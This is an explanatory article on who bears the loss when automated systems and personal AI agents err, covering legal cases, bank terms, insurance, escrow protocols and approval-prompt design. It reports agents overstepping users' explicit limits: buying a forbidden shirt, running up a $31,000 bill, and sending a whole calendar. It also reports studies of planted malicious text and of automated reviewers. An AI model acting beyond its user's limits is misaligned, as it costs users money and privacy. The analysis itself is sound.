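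The Dutch authorities labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, and some lost their jobs, homes or marriages. Eight years after the harsh treatment began, a parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), concluded that the authorities had breached basic principles of the rule of law. The whole government resigned the next month. *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (DutchNews, 2021) reports that each family was promised at least €30,000. A second inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), examined how this could have happened.

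### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan went further than the Netherlands. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to decide whether people on unemployment benefit had committed fraud, including in six years of earlier claims. The agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later admitted that it had failed to have anyone double-check the results and that the system had added large fines automatically.

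Michigan made roughly 50,000 fraud findings against unemployed people up to August 2015, some of which staff had reviewed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that 93 per cent of the findings that no human had reviewed were wrong. The state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of the total were false and was still checking others.

Those affected sued in 2015. The case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice, and the second ruling, in 2022, established that they could claim damages (Michigan Public, 2022). The state agreed to pay $20 million that October. The settlement received final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

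Most of the people accused got nothing from this settlement. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people were accused, but only about 8,100 were on the list of claimants. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000. The list was short because the Supreme Court had excluded people whose losses dated from too long before the lawsuit. Time limits like this would seriously hinder anyone who learns years later that an agent had made a decision about them.

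### A chatbot's promise

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* involved one passenger and a few hundred Canadian dollars. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. As the Canadian law firm Lerners points out, the answer linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt didn't open the link, and discovered the mistake when Air Canada employees explained the policy.

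Air Canada refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation*. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, disagreed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), fifteen months after the booking. It held that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had asked for $880 and won $650.88, according to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

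The tribunal also held that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, so it is weak authority for later cases. It is still a clear example of a company failing to shift blame to its software.

Moffatt's claim depended on the wording of the chatbot's answer. If a personal agent had asked on Moffatt's behalf and reported only "you can claim the discount later", its summary would have left out both the exact promise and the link to the page that contradicted it. Without a record of the conversation, Moffatt would have found it much harder to show whether the airline's chatbot or the agent had made the mistake.

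### The Workday lawsuit

Job applicants who suspect that software rejected them unfairly struggle to prove it, because they rarely know how the software works or even which employers use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. The timing suggests that nobody read his application, but it doesn't show why he was rejected.

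Mobley sued Workday in 2023 rather than suing each employer. The judge, Rita Lin, had to decide whether discrimination law applied to a software company that was not the employer. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found that Workday could be the employers' "agent", the legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf, because they had plausibly delegated to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

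On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to continue. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the plaintiffs had shown a sufficient connection to the state by alleging that Workday designs and runs its tools there. The law firm FMG reports that Lin also let the plaintiffs argue that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. An illness can cause such a gap, so a model could disadvantage disabled people without any information about their health.

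The plaintiffs' age claims rely on disparate impact, the legal idea that a rule can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Workday wanted a higher court to review that part of the case immediately, but Lin refused, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* recorded on 6 July.

None of these rulings establishes that Workday's tools discriminate. The company told The American Bazaar that the claims are false, that its software considers only qualifications, and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. The paired audits of language models can't settle the question either, because they didn't test Workday's products.

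Workday has tested its own software for bias, but the plaintiffs may never see the results. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the data were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. The plaintiffs could not obtain this evidence even though their case could involve hundreds of millions of job seekers, which gives them far more resources and leverage than a cleaner who suspects that a personal agent dropped her from a list.

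### Contracts made by programs

Most of these cases concern decisions about people, but *Quoine v. B2C2* concerned programs that made contracts for their owners. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where the company B2C2 traded with automated software. A serious fault in Quoine's software led to trades that gave B2C2 a large windfall, according to the law firm RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*. Quoine reversed the trades without B2C2's consent, and B2C2 sued.

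In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a unilateral mistake, a defence that can apply when one side makes a contract under a false belief and the other side knows it. Programs had made the trades with no person involved, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software had known.

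WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* describes the test as whether the programmer knew, or had reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer acted to take advantage of that mistake. The lower court had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. The Court of Appeal also considered what the programmer learned up to the time of the contract, so the test could cover a programmer who discovers a fault later and keeps the program running to exploit it.

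B2C2 won, and Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. But Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the programs in the case were deterministic, meaning they always responded to the same input in the same way. The programmer of such a program has in effect chosen the terms in advance.

That reasoning doesn't fit personal agents well. Suppose a seller's agent leaves out a zero and offers a $400 bicycle for $40, and a buyer's agent accepts within seconds. If the buyer told her agent to look for missing zeros, she intended to profit from mistakes, and the Singapore test is fairly easy to apply. If she asked only for a cheap bicycle, neither she nor the model's developer knew about the offer.

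Her agent may even have written that the price was probably a mistake. Some models did this in Allouah and colleagues' simulated shop, dismissing a lower price as a display error. *Quoine* doesn't settle whether such text would count as the buyer's knowledge. If it does, a user could lose a bargain because of a sentence in a log she never read.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on people. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives people a score for how likely they are to repay their debts and sends it to lenders.

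SCHUFA doesn't lend money, so it was unclear whether it had decided anything. Suppose a bank employee refuses every applicant with a low score. If only the refusal counts as a decision, the bank can say a human decided and the agency can say it only supplied a number. The applicant then has no protection, although the score determined the result. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

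The judgment did not find that anyone's score was wrong or state how many people had been harmed. A court in Wiesbaden had asked the question in October 2021 and waited more than two years for the answer. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether an exemption in German law allowed this kind of scoring, as Michalsons explains.

By the same reasoning, an agent that ranks thirty cleaners may effectively make the decision, even if the user clicks on the top name. But Article 22 would rarely help the other cleaners, because losing one visit is much less serious than being refused a loan. The GDPR also doesn't apply to individuals' purely personal or household activities, so a user hiring someone to clean her own flat would probably be exempt. That exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the agent, and it might not cover a landlord who uses an agent to choose tenants for several flats.

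### Decisions made for one person

People who received a Robodebt letter knew who was claiming money from them and how much. Hundreds of thousands of them had the same complaint against one defendant, which made a class action possible. The buyer who drove to Matt Robb's building for a keyboard didn't know he had been writing to software. A cleaner whom an agent leaves off a shortlist gets no letter, and the user who gave the instruction may not know the cleaner exists.

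The sums are also too small to be worth contesting. The average Robodebt was about $4,000, and Moffatt's claim was for $880. If an agent's bias costs a cleaner one $60 visit a month, she loses $720 a year, but the loss is spread across twelve decisions made for twelve households. She would have to connect those decisions to have a claim worth taking to a tribunal.

Even then, she might have no single rule to challenge. Averaging always gave the same result for the same figures, so one court declaration could cover every debt based on averaging. A language model can choose differently when a listing moves up the page or the user rewords her request. Its maker may also replace it before anyone has collected enough decisions to show a pattern. Google replaced a preview version of Gemini during Allouah and colleagues' study.

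Researchers would need records from many users to repeat what the Dutch human rights institute did. Each user has only her own agent's history, which may contain other people's names, addresses and messages. The provider may hold much more, but its records would have to include rejected options as well as completed bookings. It may also have the same legal reasons as Workday to keep its own tests private.

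In other ways, mistakes by personal agents are easier to limit. An agent can't fine people or take money from their wages, and a cleaner rejected by one household can still apply to another, if the other agents don't share the bias. A user who notices a mistake can change an instruction or stop using the agent the same day. The provider can correct a fault for everyone with one update, without waiting for a court or parliament. Whether it does depends partly on who has to pay for the mistakes in the meantime.

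## Who bears the loss when a personal agent errs

A user asks her agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, uses this dispute to show that every company involved can produce accurate records without settling who is right. The agent overreached by making a purchase the user had ruled out, but that doesn't determine who pays for the shirt.

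| Party | What it knows | What it will probably argue |
|---|---|---|
| User | She told the agent not to buy | The purchase was never hers |
| Shop | A valid order came from her account | It made an ordinary sale |
| Card issuer | The card details were correct | She gave the agent access, so the charge was authorised |
| Agent provider | Her instruction and the agent's actions | Its terms limit what it owes her |

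Under US law, an AI agent can't own property or owe money (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026), so a court has to place the loss on a person or a company.

### The contract with the shop

Two American statutes allow software to make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under its section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

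A user would probably lose if she argued that a purchase she had forbidden her agent to make was not hers. American agency law generally treats a program as a tool and holds the person who uses a tool responsible for what it does. If a court treated the agent more like a human assistant, the shop could rely on apparent authority, which exists when someone's own conduct leads others to believe that an assistant may act for her. A logged-in account with a saved card looks like permission to buy, and the shop would not have seen her instruction.

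Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an error she made in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The rule suits someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. It fits badly when a personal agent buys a shirt by mistake, because the user's own agent made the error. Most shops also show a review page before payment, which probably counts as a chance to correct the order even if only the agent sees it.

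Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) lists when one party's mistake can release her from a contract under the ordinary law of mistake. The mistake must concern a basic assumption and materially affect her, and she must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. A shop would have reason to suspect a mistake in an order for 300 shirts to a private address, but not in an order for one shirt at the normal price.

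PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes the general question of responsibility as wide open. If an agent mistakenly buys a $30 shirt, the user's realistic remedy is the shop's returns policy. American federal law gives online shoppers no general right to change their minds.

Shops may prefer to keep agents out. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts because Amazon had not agreed, even though the account holders had asked it to log in. By June the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, platforms could prevent some unwanted orders by blocking agents, but they could also block agents that help customers find a better price elsewhere.

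### Why giving access can defeat a claim

The user may have a better chance of recovering the money from her card issuer. The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit. The agent had no actual authority to buy the shirt, but it may well have had apparent authority. If the user keeps the shirt, she has also benefited.

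The same Act lets a user dispute a charge for goods she did not accept, if she writes to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. A user who refuses the parcel may therefore do better to dispute the charge on that ground than to claim it was unauthorised.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E apply to debit cards and bank transfers. If a thief uses a stolen card, the customer can lose at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days. If she reports it later, the limit rises to $500, and there is no limit for transfers that occur more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorized one.

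These limits don't cover transfers by someone the customer gave her card or login to, unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, a customer who lets a relative or colleague make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave. Backbase, which sells software to banks, quotes the example of someone who gives a friend his cards to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla instead, the bank doesn't have to reimburse the cardholder.

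It is uncertain how this rule applies to software, because the regulation refers to transfers by a "person". The customer could argue that a program isn't a person, so the exception for people with access doesn't apply. But an unauthorised transfer must also come from a person other than the customer, so the bank could reply that she made the transfer herself if only a program was involved. She could name the agent's provider as the other person, but she gave the provider her login, so the exception could then apply.

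### What banks told customers in autumn 2026

In September 2026 a group of banks including Bank of America, Capital One and ING cautioned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and industry standards (Revell 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports the banks' view that a customer who authorised an AI to make purchases may have to pay even if it misunderstood her.

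Banks then changed their contracts. Mark (2026), in *Banks warn customers*, reports that Citi, PNC, Citizens, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have moved to limit their responsibility for outside agents. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that several of them are building their own AI assistants.

Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that it may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and that it may block some tools. The terms took effect on 24 November. The clause itself appears to be stricter. As quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), it treats an agent's transactions as "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you".

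Wells Fargo's November terms treat an AI agent much like a human delegate. Under the May version of the bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers were already responsible for everything their human delegates did with an account, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it.

The May agreement also sent most disputes to private arbitration and barred class actions. Under terms like these, thousands of customers who each lost $30 to the same fault could not sue together the way people with false Robodebts did, and would have to bring separate cases.

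It is unclear how far the new terms can reduce customers' rights. Congress barred banks from using contracts to waive the protections of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a clause can't authorise a transfer that the law treats as unauthorised. The clauses matter most where the law is unclear, as it is for agents. They also make it important to revoke an agent's access properly. Under Regulation E, revocation depends on notifying the bank, so disconnecting the agent in its own settings may not be enough. Mark reports that banks tell customers to keep written proof when they revoke access.

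Banks do have a reasonable argument. They can't see the conversation in which the user told her agent not to buy, and they can't tell whether the agent disobeyed her or she regrets the purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, sees possible gaps in how both federal payment laws apply to agents, but does not call for immediate new regulation.

### What the provider owes

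The agent provider's records contain the user's instruction, which is her best evidence, but its terms may let her recover little. OpenAI's American terms in 2025, for example, limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. That would cover the price of the shirt several times over, but less than 1 per cent of the $31,000 bill that Sebastian Heyneman's agent ran up.

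She could also claim that the agent was defective or that its maker was careless. Frankfurt Kurnit's analysis lists missing safeguards and a failure to warn users as possible grounds, and notes that Florida's attorney general has used a product liability theory against OpenAI. But courts are usually reluctant to award damages under product liability or negligence law when the only harm is lost money.

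The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers only injury, damaged property and the destruction of data that people don't use for work. A user might therefore have a claim if an agent wiped a drive of family photographs, but would not if it bought an unwanted shirt.

### The same shirt in Europe

Undoing a mistaken purchase is easier in the EU and UK, where the law lets consumers cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The user therefore doesn't have to prove what she told her agent. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, though she may have to pay for the return. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms, restaurants or events booked for a particular date, so it wouldn't remove a cancellation fee for an unwanted restaurant booking.

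EU law also requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that placing an order means they must pay, usually by pressing a clearly labelled button. If the button's label is unclear, the order does not bind the consumer. It is uncertain whether an agent that presses a correctly labelled button gives that acknowledgement on behalf of a user who told it not to buy.

Payment law is also more favourable to her. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the matching UK regulations, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. A bank's record that someone entered the right details doesn't always prove consent. But if she approved the payment in her banking app without reading it, she will find it hard to deny consenting. And if she gave the agent her password, the bank could accuse her of gross negligence, which can make a customer liable for the whole loss.

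The consumer organisation Which? says that British payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale, and that this is largely why fully autonomous shopping is not readily available in the UK. The requirement prevents some of the disputes that American users face after a purchase, but it also makes agents less convenient.

### Claims by people the agent rejected

The user at least has a contract with her agent's provider, but a cleaner whom the agent removed from a shortlist has no contract with either of them. If the cleaner, Fatima, finds out that the agent rejected her because of her name, she could consider suing the user or the provider.

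Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main American law against discrimination at work, applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, so it doesn't cover a household. An older statute, section 1981, gives people of every race the same right to make contracts and applies to private individuals. But Fatima would have to prove that the discrimination was intentional and that she would have got the job otherwise. The user may never have seen her listing, and a preference a model picked up in training is hard to describe as anyone's intention.

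People who reply to an advertisement for a spare room have even less protection. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a flatmate. A landlord who uses an agent to choose tenants for a large building is not exempt.

The theory in the Workday case, that a screening company can be the employers' agent, is one possible basis for holding a personal agent's provider liable. However, it relies on duties that the law places on employers. A household that falls outside Title VII has no such duty, so the provider has none to share.

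Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. Fatima would still have to prove that she lost the work because of her name, and she would need the agent's records to do so.

Someone who dealt directly with an agent has a simpler claim. The man who drove to Matt Robb's building had messages from Robb's own account accepting his price for the keyboard. He could argue that Robb had sold it to him, on the same grounds that let the shop hold the user to buying the shirt. He would recover little more than the cost of a tank of petrol and the extra he would have to pay for another keyboard.

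### Holding the user responsible

Most of the American rules already place the loss on the user. Strict responsibility would make this explicit, and she would pay for whatever her agent did, however careful she had been. The rule is simple, and it would let shops accept agents' orders without worrying about instructions they can't see. The user also chooses the agent, decides what it can access and benefits from its work.

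Users can't inspect or repair the model behind a personal agent. Suppose one fault makes an agent buy a nonreturnable $30 shirt for each of 10,000 users. The total loss is $300,000, and a provider that had to pay it would spend $100,000 on a repair to avoid it. If each user pays for her own shirt instead, the provider may do nothing until customers leave. Users could protect themselves by checking every step, but that could take as much work as doing the shopping themselves.

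GLEIF (2026), a foundation that runs a global system for identifying companies, argues that existing law can allocate these losses but that there is no practical way yet to prove what authority an agent had. Better evidence, such as a signed purchase mandate, would help the user against her provider but, on its own, would help her less against the shop or the bank. Even perfect proof that she had forbidden the purchase would not defeat apparent authority or change the Regulation E commentary on people who exceed their permission.

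### Making the provider pay

A provider can see faults across many users, correct them with one update and spread the cost over all subscriptions. If it had to refund unauthorised purchases, it would also have a financial reason to test for such faults before release.

It is hard to decide what counts as the agent's mistake. An instruction such as "Do not buy it" is clear, but many users ask for "a nice shirt" and dislike what arrives. Some would blame the agent for a purchase they regretted. A provider facing such claims might make the agent ask for approval so often that it becomes tedious to use, or refuse to let it handle payments at all. Provider liability also works badly for free software such as OpenClaw, where the user may run a program written by volunteers with a model from a company.

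A narrower rule would make providers pay only when their agent broke an explicit limit, such as a ban on buying or a maximum price. It would cover the shirt and Heyneman's speaking slot but not the overpriced $78 bicycle, which was within the user's limit.

### Shared rules like those for cards

Payment card rules divide the loss rather than assigning all of it to whoever was at fault. The customer's share is capped at a small, known amount, and the bank usually handles her claim before it tries to recover the money from someone else. A similar rule for agents might make the user responsible for the first $50 of an unauthorised purchase and divide the rest between the provider and the card issuer. Users would know in advance the most they could lose, and disputes over the rest would be between companies that have lawyers.

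The comparison with stolen cards has limits. A bank investigating a theft asks whether the customer made the payment. With an agent, everyone may agree on who made the payment but disagree about what the customer wanted. To settle that, the bank would need records from the agent's provider, and shops could end up paying for errors they had no way to notice.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would address part of this problem. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the standards agency NIST to develop ways to verify the agents' authority. As Luitel points out, the bill would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the shop's order and the charge.

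### Insurance for agent errors

In April 2026, American Express announced the first protection from a card company against agents' purchasing errors, according to Fortune (2026). Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company will cover purchases that differ from what the cardholder approved, provided the agent is registered and has sent the company the cardholder's confirmed intention to buy. The cardholder must also try to return the item first, where possible. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* listed American Express as the only credit card provider with such protection.

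Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* illustrates the company's cover for agent errors with a user who asks for a quiet hotel room under $250 and gets one next to a busy street. Under the terms, American Express may refuse claims based on subjective words such as "best". It could refuse this one because "quiet" is debatable, though the price is easy to check.

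The shirt order raises a different problem because the user never intended to buy anything. There was no confirmed intention for the agent to send, so a strict reading of the terms would exclude her from coverage. The company plans to let verified agents pay only after the cardholder has approved a purchase, which should stop the order before she needs insurance. An agent using card details saved on a shop's website might get around that check.

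Wider insurance would have to allow for many agents making the same error at once. If an insurer covers 100,000 independent purchases and each has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, it can expect about 1,000 claims and will very rarely get more than 1,100. But if all the agents shared a model, an update that raised the failure rate to 10 per cent would bring about 10,000 claims. To cover that risk, the insurer would need larger reserves and would charge more.

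### Escrow and underwriting

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a reimbursement protocol called the Agentic Risk Standard. The protocol fixes in advance who holds the money at each stage of a job and what happens if the job fails.

Some jobs, such as writing a report, put only the agent's fee at risk. The protocol holds that fee in escrow, an account that neither side can empty alone, until an evaluator has checked the work. Other jobs put the user's own money at risk before anyone can check the result. For these, an underwriter can promise to reimburse her in return for a premium. The paper gives the example of Andy, whose assistant hires another agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

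1. Both sides sign an agreement that sets out the task, the deadline and a $2 fee.
2. Andy's assistant places the fee in escrow.
3. The underwriter asks Andy for a premium of $0.20 and the hired agent for $1 as collateral.
4. The assistant approves the release of the $10, and either Andy or the underwriter must approve it too.
5. The hired agent changes the money, and an evaluator compares the bank's receipt with the agreement.
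6. If the job succeeded, the hired agent receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss up to a limit, and the hired agent may lose its collateral.

If Andy refuses the premium, the job can go ahead only after he has accepted the full risk himself.

The figures imply a maximum failure rate. If a failure loses the whole $10 and the underwriter keeps the $1 collateral, it pays out $9 net. To break even on a $0.20 premium, it can afford a failure rate of:

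0.20 / 9 ≈ 2.2%

That is about one job in 45, before the underwriter's costs and profit. Nobody knows whether real agents are that reliable at a given task. Hua and colleagues tested the protocol in a simulation where failure rates were set as inputs, so their results can't show what cover would cost. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that the researchers accept that pricing these risks accurately will be the real bottleneck.

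*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes a simpler arrangement without an underwriter. The buyer's money stays on hold for a limited time, and the seller then either collects it or refunds it. A one-day hold would let the user cancel the shirt before the shop was paid, if she noticed the order in time. But the shop would have to wait for its money on every sale, including the great majority that nobody disputes.

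The Agentic Risk Standard would do little in the shirt example if the agent used a saved card. Finding a shirt puts none of the user's money at risk, so the protocol would protect only the fee for the search. It is also better suited to mistakes by a hired agent than to mistakes by the user's own agent. Suppose Andy asks his assistant to exchange $10, and it signs an agreement to exchange $100. The hired agent exchanges $100 as agreed and the evaluator approves the job, so Andy has no grounds for a claim. He could have prevented the mistake only by noticing the wrong amount when he paid the premium.

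## Approvals, limits and records

Andy's last protection against changing ten times too much money was a screen with a request to approve a premium. Many personal agents also rely on approval prompts, which require the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. An agent's maker can also restrict what the agent is able to do, whatever the model decides, and keep records that help the user find a mistake afterwards.

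### When an agent should ask

A prompt is worth showing if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the interruption:

p × c × L > k

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the user notices the mistake when prompted, L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and k is the cost of interrupting her. If a prompt takes half a minute and she values her time at $30 an hour, k is 25 cents.

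The table uses invented probabilities to apply the rule to a $30 shirt and to a $31,000 commitment, which matches the bill that Sebastian Heyneman's agent ran up.

| Action | p | c | L | Expected saving | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt the user can return for $5 in time and postage | 2% | 50% | $5 | $0.05 | No |
| Shirt with no returns | 2% | 50% | $30 | $0.30 | Just |
| Shirt with no returns, user approves by habit | 2% | 5% | $30 | $0.03 | No |
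| $31,000 commitment | 2% | 50% | $31,000 | $310 | Yes |
| $31,000 commitment, user approves by habit | 2% | 5% | $31,000 | $31 | Yes |

Whether the agent should ask before buying the shirt is a close call, and a good returns policy is enough to decide it. The case for asking before the commitment is much stronger, because with an attentive user it would be worthwhile even if the agent made such a mistake only once in 62,000 times. But if the user approves by habit, the prompt saves $31 on average and leaves an expected loss of $589, so a prompt alone is poor protection for a decision of this size.

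The agent also cannot reliably estimate p. If it has lost the instruction "do not buy", it has no reason to doubt the purchase. It is easier to establish how large a payment is and whether anyone can reverse it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by these two features. The gate blocks forbidden actions, allows harmless ones and sends the rest to a person.

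The rule treats each action separately, like the expected-utility models that Horvitz proposed for single decisions. But in a long task, an early mistake also spoils later work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. To find an error, most of them read the record from the beginning, then corrected the faulty step and had the agent redo what followed. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of 30, it has to redo 26 steps when the user checks only at the end, but only six when she also checks at step 10.

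Zhou and colleagues built a model that places intermediate checks to minimise the total expected time, and tested it with 48 people. Tasks took 13.5 per cent less time than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks. The model includes only time, so it would need an extra term for steps that spend money or are irreversible.

### Approval by habit

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Approval prompts also make correction take extra effort, because approving takes one click, while refusing means working out what is wrong and what the agent should do instead.

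Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports a test of approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

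Each unnecessary prompt may therefore lower c for the prompts that follow. For a $31,000 commitment with a 2 per cent chance of error, a drop in c from 17 to 5 per cent raises the expected loss by about $74, far more than the $12.50 of the user's time that 50 prompts take.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

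Anthropic used its results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, a model that checks each action and blocks risky ones. The reviewer stopped 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. On 22 October, the company announced the reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

The testers were working on projects that weren't their own, so they had little to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks that matched their real work. A user spending her own money may also check more carefully than a paid tester, though perhaps not after she has already answered dozens of prompts that week.

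Years of delegating to an agent could make a user worse at judging its decisions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rely on automation lose practice in the skills they need to supervise it. Their paper reviews earlier research and has no new experiment. Someone whose personal agent has booked all her flights for two years, for example, may no longer notice that a 40-minute connection is too short.

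### What a prompt should show

Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found products that ask only "Allow this action?" without context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 31 of them, users had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts.

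A request for approval can describe the next step accurately and still hide a problem. Suppose a user asks her agent to tell a plumber when she is free, and nothing else. The agent copies her whole calendar, including two hospital appointments, into a file called "availability" and asks whether it may send the file to the plumber. The recipient and the file name both look right, so she may approve the request without realizing that the file contains her whole calendar.

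*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on cases that included this sort of hidden violation. In the study, malicious text planted in the agent's material caused the violations, but an honest mistake could have the same result. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind of prompt, each made 12 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions.

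| Prompt | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Description with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original limit and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a short statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

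For the plumber, the consequence statement might be "This file contains your whole calendar, and the plumber will receive it." Such a statement seems to help people use a log, but the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. It also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with either prompt. The best prompt took twice as long to answer as the short one, and people who saw it still approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden actions. That prompt makes sense for a large payment or a message to a stranger, but probably not for moving a dentist's appointment.

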